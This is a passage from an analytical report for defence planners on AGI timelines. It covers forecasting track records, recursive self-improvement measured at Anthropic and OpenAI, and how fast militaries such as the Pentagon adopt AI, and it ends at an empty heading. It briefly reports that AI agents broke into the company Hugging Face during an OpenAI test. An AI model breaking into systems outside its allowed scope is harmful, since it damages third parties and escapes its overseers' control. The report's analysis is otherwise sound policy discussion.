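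Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. METR's time horizons, coding tests and mathematics tests mostly measure work that a computer can check. An analyst who gives two of these results a likelihood ratio of nine each and treats them as independent would raise a 10 percent probability to 90 percent, though both results may reflect a single fact about how developers train models.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who think a 5 percent chance of AGI within five years is enough to act on, might find even the top row of the table worrying. Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI at approximately zero, would barely change that estimate. Someone who starts at one in a thousand would reach about 1 percent after seeing evidence that is nine times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not.

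### How the forecasts have scored

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores fairly consistently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting on all kinds of questions, for the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The experts gave 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters usually rely on base rates, so their low estimate shows the risk of relying too heavily on the history of overhyped technologies.

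People close to the technology have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025), Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, recalled seeing reasonable arguments that AI would reach a time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic that November was about two times. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published in Planned Obsolescence, says that Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 on January 14 and found within weeks that those on software engineering were much too low.

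*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast from the concerned side, and it gave figures that others could check. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario and found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. Outsiders had noticed the lag by August 2025, when readers pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo 2025) and the comments below it that GPT-5's 80 percent time horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months late, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

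AI progress now appears to be ahead of the scenario by one measure and behind it by another. Mowshowitz considers METR's November findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of it because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores there have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100.

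Predictions of a plateau have their own mixed record. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Some evidence that OpenAI released in November 2026 supports him more than one might expect. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, prior to any further training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The measure began improving again with GPT-5.3 and was far better by GPT-6.2.

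If the measurements are accurate, people who said this first stage of training had stalled were right about OpenAI for nearly three years. They were wrong to conclude that AI would stall, because the company's gains in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. But the measurements may be wrong, since OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact.

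Whichever side is right, defence planners can learn from this record. Forecasts that AI would not pass a well-defined test by a given date have usually been wrong, and forecasts that passing the test would let AI do the corresponding job have often been wrong too.

### What would move each side

Concerned analysts should lengthen their timelines if success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks stopped rising while benchmark scores kept climbing, since that would suggest that benchmarks no longer tracked performance on real work. Skeptics should shorten theirs if METR's staff started to use evaluations that AI had designed, or if a model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Kapoor, of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He would find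 it harder to explain models starting to do well on those tasks.

Some of the evidence that could change either side's view is not public. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's November report, citing competition, and one skeptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried than the skeptic, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

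OpenAI's figures allow a test of the trend in October 2027. Naam calculated an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes on OpenAI researchers' own tasks for October 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will be a little over two hours a year later. If it is still under half an hour then, extrapolators will need to explain why the trend on METR's chart should ever reach ordinary work.

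## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up AI

METR's chart and OpenAI's task figures show how fast AI has improved while people did most of the research. The pace might change if AI did the research instead. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

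Researchers now call AI doing AI research recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they define it differently. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even when people still do almost all of the work. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reserves it for a model that builds its successor with no human help. RSI has begun by the looser definition, but nobody has achieved it by the stricter one. For a forecast, it matters more whether each improvement in AI would speed up the next.

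### The loop and its tipping point

Research produces better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing power. On the same chips, the developer can then train a more capable model, which does more research. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, has fallen by a factor of about 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

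Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, algorithmic efficiency doubles in the first 12 months, and each doubling lets the AI do twice as much research a month. If the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the first, it takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.6 ÷ 2). If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 15 months.

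| Doubling of efficiency | Each needs 1.6 times the research of the last | Each needs 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| 3rd | 7.7 months | 18.8 months |
| 4th | 6.1 months | 23.4 months |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 29.3 months |
| All five | about 40 months | about 98 months |

If AI does the research, progress speeds up when each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the research effort of the one before. Economists usually measure this by how many doublings of efficiency a developer gets from doubling its total research effort. If each doubling takes 1.6 times the effort of the last, the developer gets about one and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes 2.5 times the effort, the developer gets about three quarters, and progress fades unless it adds chips or people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in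 industries from farming to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort. That suggests improvements get harder to find, but it doesn't show whether each doubling in AI takes more or less than twice the effort of the last.

If the pattern in the 1.6 column continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after five years. That is impossible, so the practical question is what would run out first.

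### Experiments and human review

A ten-day research project might include three days of waiting for experiments to run and for colleagues to check the results. If AI does the other seven days' work ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 days, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below three. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this limit because its Claude models write so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

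Review might get faster if people came to trust AI to do it, but computing power is harder to increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, and only 10 percent for final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so many would have to wait to run their experiments. Better researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer. One attempt to estimate this from laboratories' spending was inconclusive.

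In August 2026, security restrictions cut the chips used for OpenAI's Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI reported that researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, making up about 85 percent of the drop. The researchers apparently had plenty of experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips are the scarce input.

New algorithms may also need bigger computers to be very useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this gap is unavoidable, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit big computers because they expected to have them, and might find other kinds if they stopped getting more chips.

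AI could also be much better at some parts of AI research than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by just under half, and further gains in the first process barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with the biggest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

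### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent by August. Claude did at least large chunks of the task in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was fully autonomous in none of it.

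The index has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and has acknowledged that its own models did the rating. It also measures AI's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster.

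Anthropic estimated a smaller speedup than the index might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This would amount to quadrupling the research staff only if an agent's day were worth a person's, which OpenAI doesn't claim. It says people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks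 of four to eight hours, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its usage figures. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

These figures don't show whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by giving agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two case studies are very thin evidence, though they fit METR's later finding that models couldn't design useful evaluations. Anthropic, however, found that its 2025 models made better research decisions than its staff half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

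Naam, who disputes the use of METR's chart, asked in a September essay where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reported rising success rates in November, which makes that reading hard to defend. His point about reliability has held up better. If people must check an agent's work every 15 minutes, they will limit the pace of research.

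### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey gave little information about risk. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

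Anthropic then gave METR access to its training data, its use of computing power, its results on unreleased models and its staff, from August 12 to October 29. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the extra speed to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

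Taking 80 percent of the extra speed gives a pace of about 1.8 times from AI alone, which is consistent with Anthropic's August statement. A rough calculation shows how the rest of the work could limit the gain. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had been half the work and nothing else had sped up, an eightfold gain would make the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful code, but the calculation suggests that any further speed-up has to come from AI taking over other work, such as choosing experiments and judging their results.

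The doubling could be exaggerated. METR noted that the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The doubling could also understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the review and had no confidence in the conclusion.

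Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, though it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares.

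### Is the loop strong enough?

A doubling of pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Good coding tools may have given researchers a large one-time gain, and the pace could stay at its new level. Computing power also grew throughout METR's review, whereas a self-sustaining loop would speed up even if computing power stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far away that is. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it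 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They also note that speeding up people speeds up research by less, because research also needs chips. The feedback loop was therefore probably weaker than 9 percent suggests. However, an average over this period hides any recent rise, and they think the gain per point has been growing.

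In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would almost exactly meet the threshold. But newer models have presumably gained more points than that, and METR gave the polls very little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the whole company's.

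The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold for the largest training runs to tenfold for the whole development process. Changing only this estimate in their calculation gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent |
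| 3-fold (their choice) | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 7 percent |

With the tenfold estimate, their own 9 percent would already be enough. An error in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort has produced less progress than they assumed, and the threshold is higher. "Not yet strong enough" is a fair best guess for a skeptic to make, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

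### Warning time

Suppose an analyst thinks AGI is ten years away at the 2024 pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and stays there, AGI is five years away. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the first year brings two years' worth of progress, the second brings four, and AGI arrives halfway through the third. A government that buys equipment on a ten-year cycle could adjust its plans if it had five years, but with two and a half it would mostly have to use what it already had.

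AI that does AI research would also weaken the skeptics' use of history, because none of the technologies they cite did much of its own research. For example, in the base rate from years of failed attempts, every calendar year is one try. If a year of AI-assisted research counts as two, the next ten years count as twenty. The chance of success in those ten years rises from 12 to 22 percent if the count starts in 1956, and from 40 to 57 percent if it starts in 2012.

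If the feedback loop fades, progress will again depend mainly on chips, electricity and money. Planning on ordinary timescales would be much safer, partly because foreign intelligence agencies can see data centres and power stations being built but can't easily see an improvement in an algorithm. METR published its estimate a year after the speed-up began, even though it had Anthropic's permission to look. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, warns that governments may find it hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It adds that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

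A weaker loop could still matter for security. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that a computer can check than across the whole economy. Hacking is one of those skills, so analysts worried about RAND's "wonder weapon" could see one arrive early, while productivity statistics barely moved and analysts who watch how armies change noticed very little.

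Companies or governments might also slow the loop on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Local opposition has a more immediate effect on the supply of chips. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

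### The measurement that would settle it

Whether AI would speed up its own development depends largely on how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve by a given amount. The best way to measure this would be a randomised trial in which a laboratory gave some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same number of chips, and compared what the two groups achieved after a few months. The laboratory would have to measure output by the improvements that made it into the next model, because lines of code and hours of agent time have risen much faster than the pace of progress.

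As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring very little, computing power is the bottleneck, and automated researchers would add little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. There is almost no public data on the cost of the agents, although automation would show up in that figure.

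Companies don't need to publish all of this for governments to use it, because a government could read the unredacted figures in confidence. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies to rivals. OpenAI has said the law should require companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly, so it would be awkward for the company to refuse a private request for the figures.

In the meantime, METR's estimate is a baseline for a simpler test. If models at Anthropic are still improving at about twice the old pace in October 2027, the speed-up was probably a one-time gain from better tools. If they are improving at three or four times the old pace without faster growth in computing power, the skeptics will need a new explanation.

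## How fast militaries and governments take up AI

Even if AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, armies will benefit only as fast as their people learn to use it. AGI-skeptical analysts expect that learning to take years, however fast AI improves, but many AGI-concerned analysts expect AI to do a growing share of the work.

### Money and organisational change

The skeptics' best-known theory is adoption-capacity theory, from Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. It uses two factors to explain why armed forces take up some ways of fighting quickly and others slowly or never. The first is money, mainly the technology's unit cost and whether civilians also buy it. The second is organisational capital, a force's ability to change its doctrine, training and career paths.

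According to *Book Review*, a critical account in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, Horowitz judges that ability by how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. He compares four innovations by their cost and how much reorganisation they require. Aircraft carriers are high on both, and battleships are in the middle on both. Nuclear weapons cost a lot but change less about how a force works. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt.

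The aircraft carrier is the case most relevant to AI, because the country that invented it fell behind in using it. Britain launched HMS *Argus* in September 1918, and no other country had a recognisable carrier when the First World War ended, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-War*. But by 1919 the Royal Navy had lost control of its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force. British officers who wanted to fly had to join the RAF, which promoted believers in strategic bombing, and those who stayed in the navy mostly saw aircraft as spotters for battleship guns.

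*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) explains how the US Navy let officers fly without ruining their careers. The navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1925 law reserved the command of carriers for aviators. Officers at the Naval War College learned from war games that a fleet's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air. Captain Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* in 1925 and worked out how to launch and land more planes. The navy considered the ship operational by 1926, and two much larger carriers joined its exercises from 1929 to 1931. Even so, American carriers became a mature, independent strike force only in 1944, 26 years after *Argus*.

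Both organisation and technical limits caused delay. Van Tol points out that the bombs of the 1920s couldn't sink warships, and that naval aircraft couldn't have carried bombs powerful enough to do so. Better engineering would have shortened the American delay, but it wouldn't have restored the pilots the Royal Navy had lost.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz warned that, with AI, the United States could repeat Britain's mistake. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which suggests that militaries won't adopt all its uses at once. A program that finds software flaws is cheap and fits easily into a hacking unit's existing work, so his theory implies it should spread fast. A program that takes over planning from staff officers might be just as cheap, but it threatens many careers, so it should spread slowly.

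Horowitz's theory explains past delays better than it predicts how long the next one will last. *Book Review* argues that he never properly defines organisational capital, so it is easy to conclude that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. Scholars writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an international security forum, think size would be a better measure of terrorist groups' flexibility than age, which he uses. A skeptic can therefore use the theory to argue that reorganising will take much longer than buying AI, but not that it will take ten years.

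It may also understate the role of motivation. North Korea wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to build them despite its poverty, but a bomb requires little reorganisation, so the example shows only that motivation can make up for a lack of money. Ukraine is a better test because it did reorganise, creating a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

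### Ding on spreading a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains on its rivals mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, across many industries, even if another country invented them or leads the industries that make them.

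One of Ding's cases is Japan in the 1980s. It led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that Japan fell short because the United States succeeded at putting computers into ordinary workplaces, an effort that relied on a large supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Japan's property and stock market crash probably mattered too, and one case can't separate the two causes. Ding also studies slow shifts in national productivity, which are of little use to a planner trying to predict who would win a cyber conflict next year.

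Ding has concluded that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because people with the right skills work throughout its economy. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead in deployment, citing more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots. Both claims may be true, since a country can have many chatbot users but too few engineers to rebuild its firms around AI, and the engineers matter more under Ding's theory.

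### What the Pentagon does with its chatbots

The Pentagon has recently run a very large test of how fast a military can take up AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. The platform started with 80,000 users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported over a million two months later, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million in early July.

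Some of these figures are hard to interpret. A count of unique users includes people who logged in once and never came back, and Constantin uses "daily users" for what other reports call "users". The newest figure is the most informative. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported weekly use equal to about two thirds of the roughly three million people for whom the Pentagon built the site. Theories of slow adoption would not have predicted that much use within ten months.

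US defense personnel use generative AI mostly for office work. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award paperwork, but some doubted that it would ever be a "military force multiplier". Officials have also used it to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). An industry adviser quoted in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* said the department wasn't putting its AI agents "at the pointy end of the spear" and was choosing paperwork problems that everyone has. Similarly, the Royal Navy used its first carrier aircraft to do an existing job a little better.

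Some projects are closer to combat. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network to shorten the time between finding a target and a commander's decision, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The launch doesn't show that the military is using the system, and the department publishes much less about such systems than about its chatbots.

Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the security approval a system needs before it can run on military networks can take up to two years, by which time the software may be out of date. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that waits two years will arrive when the newest models can complete tasks 64 times as long. The Pentagon can avoid much of this delay if it approves a platform once and then swaps in newer models. But after it announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join its GenAI.mil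 portal, staff waited until August 31 to get it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Claude never joined the portal, because of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the military could use it.

The department's data is another obstacle. In October, officials described 800 data sources across the department, and the Defense Logistics Agency was still trying to establish one authoritative source for supply information, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). If two databases disagree about how many spare engines a base has, a chatbot connected to both may give a confident answer based on the wrong one. The agency also said that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, so even if AI predicts a shortage sooner, the parts still have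 to be manufactured.

American businesses offer a civilian comparison. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to almost 10 percent two years later. The bureau then broadened the question, which immediately raised the figure. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031.

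GenAI.mil has spread much faster, but the two figures measure different things. A general can order a million people to log in to a website, while companies choose whether to buy software. Neither figure shows how many organisations have changed the way they work, which took the US Navy 26 years.

### Would better AI shorten the process?

Suppose a military needs ten years to get a new system from the first proposal into general use. That would still take seven years if AI did 30 percent of the work instantly, and two years if it did 80 percent. As with automated research, the steps that AI can't do limit how fast adoption can go. Faster AI research speeds up adoption only if it increases the share of the work that AI can do and that people allow it to do.

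The table splits the ten years into steps. The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides would have to disagree.

| Step | Years today | Years left if AI does 30 percent | Years left if AI does 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the need and find the money | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Write the software and connect it to existing systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Test it and approve it | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
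| Clean up and share the data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrain people and change how units work | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Both sides can accept that AI will write the software. They differ most about budgets, approval and retraining, where much of the delay comes from people who disagree, have other things to do or don't want their jobs to change. Skeptics have to explain why AI wouldn't speed up those steps much, and concerned analysts have to explain how more capable AI would lead Congress to pass a budget in six months.

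This arithmetic overstates the time AI would save, because real steps overlap. If an agency already cleans up its data while it waits for funding, doing that work instantly saves no time. The arithmetic may also understate how much adoption could speed up, because governments can shorten some steps just by deciding to, as Ukraine did, and a frightening demonstration of AI might persuade them to do so.

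### If AI does the integration work

Concerned analysts can point to cases where AI already does some of the work of adopting AI. At Fort Campbell, a Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team also built a tool that cut the time needed to write incident reports for the World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The Army took under three months to develop a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

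The team and the Army reported these figures themselves, but even if somewhat exaggerated, they are good evidence that the number in the software row of the table can fall close to zero. They are weaker evidence about retraining, because the team at Fort Campbell had to sit with the soldiers to learn what they needed, then recruited the cyber officers involved to spread the tool to other units. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said that some Marines "just jump in and use it" and others are very hesitant. He thinks training is the key to further adoption. An AI tutor could do a lot of that training, though it might not persuade the people who avoid AI.

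Approval is harder to speed up. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that write some of the compliance documents, which Stanley said people now have to type out every time, but officials still have to read them. In February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions and didn't expect to fill the rest during its reorganisation, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which summarises a Defense News story on a report by Congress's watchdog. If documents arrive ten times faster and the same three people review them, the backlog will grow.

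AI could review the documents too, if officials trusted it to. Army Cyber Command shows how that trust might grow. It began developing agents for a few cyber roles in April 2026 and has since planned a defensive team of them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). People still check all the agents' work, and the command will loosen that rule only as the agents prove reliable.

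How long it takes to show that an agent is reliable depends on how often its task comes up. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tries, a unit needs to see about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure. An agent that sorts network alerts could reach that number in a day, but one that advises on whether to shoot down an unidentified aircraft might not face 3,000 real cases in a century. Simulations can help, as the games at the Naval War College did, but the navy kept correcting its games with results from real ships. So a reasonable guess is that AI will speed up its own adoption a lot in network defence, paperwork and logistics, and much less in command.

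### If a rival adopts faster

Slow American adoption would matter more if China's forces moved quickly. The Cipher Brief piece says that American certification of AI vendors and models can take over a year, while the Chinese government reviews models before their public release, which makes them easier to deploy. This is thin evidence that China's forces are ahead, because the piece gives no figures on how much the Chinese military uses AI, and a review before public release doesn't test whether a model works on a warship.

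If the claim is right, it mostly strengthens Horowitz and Kahn's advice to spend on adoption. Danzig is more worried than they are but reaches the same conclusion. The Pentagon "doesn't need a wake-up call about AI", he told ChinaTalk; it needs to get out of bed. He wants it to build expertise and relationships with the leading companies now, because an organisation that can absorb today's AI will be quicker to absorb whatever comes next. He also doubts that AI will move at the pace of past changes. The shift from feudalism to markets took about two centuries, and he thinks AI could bring changes as large in less than a decade. His estimate is a guess, but the advice to start now doesn't depend on it.

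### If attackers need no procurement system

Skeptics expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough for governments to see the effects coming. But criminal gangs have no bureaucracy to reorganise and usually lose little when a break-in fails. If a gang needs six months to prepare an attack and AI does 80 percent of the work, it would be ready in about five weeks, while the hospital it attacks might need years to buy and install AI-based defences. The attack would then do harm before the adoption that skeptics are watching for.

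This is the concerned analysts' best reply, because it follows from the theory of slow adoption. Horowitz expects cheap innovations to threaten established powers, and he expects rigid organisations to adopt late. The scholars who prefer to measure flexibility by size would also expect small groups to move first. The AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test that OpenAI was running, did not depend on a procurement process either.

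Skeptics have some good answers. Attackers are organisations too, and they can also struggle to adopt new methods. Horowitz counts suicide bombing as hard to adopt even though it costs almost nothing, and a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and people with practical skill. Defenders can also bypass bureaucracy. Companies such as Apple and Google send security fixes to huge numbers of devices without any agency having to reorganise. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos.

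The answers about laboratories and practical skill are more convincing for weapons than for hacking. Automatic updates protect a new phone well, but hospitals, power companies and armies run old machines that they can't easily update or switch off. A head start helps only until someone else releases a comparable model. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in October that attackers might use AI whatever the government's policy, so defenders need it as well. A government can accept that argument and still expect AI to change armies slowly, but it should then approve defensive cyber tools first and not assume that slow adoption elsewhere means it has time.

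### Signs that adoption is speeding up

The number of people who log in to GenAI.mil is no longer a useful measure of adoption, because it is already close to its maximum.

| Measure | Latest reading | A sign of faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval for new software | Up to two years | Most approvals take under three months |
| Delay between announcing a model and military staff getting it | Almost seven months for ChatGPT | A few weeks, including on secret networks |
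| Human checks on Army cyber agents | All work | Whole tasks with only spot checks |
| Firms using AI, on the Census Bureau's current question | 22 percent | Growth well above half a point a month |

Faster Pentagon approvals would be the clearest evidence that AI is speeding up its own adoption, provided they came from the pilot agents and not from dropping checks. A skeptic could reasonably argue that a rise in the Census figure shows only that more firms have bought a chatbot.

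Changes in careers and units would be better evidence, though harder to count. The 1925 law on carrier commands showed that the US Navy had begun to reorganise around aircraft almost twenty years before the concept matured. An equivalent now might be a rule that reserves certain commands for officers who have run AI units, or a headquarters that halves its planning staff and does better in exercises than one that didn't. A ten-year estimate for adoption will look too long if such changes appear across several services by 2028, but about right if two million people are still using AI mostly to write memos.

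## Whether arriving first would bring lasting advantage

Slow adoption would matter less to a country whose head start in AGI gave it a decisive advantage. But arriving first might not bring that advantage, because rivals might copy the breakthrough within months or be able to protect themselves without copying it.

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House published five papers they had commissioned on the AGI race (Kreps and colleagues). None of them argues that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others for good. Two of the editors, Mitre and Horowitz, disagree about how much governments should organise themselves around AGI.

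### How a lead could become decisive

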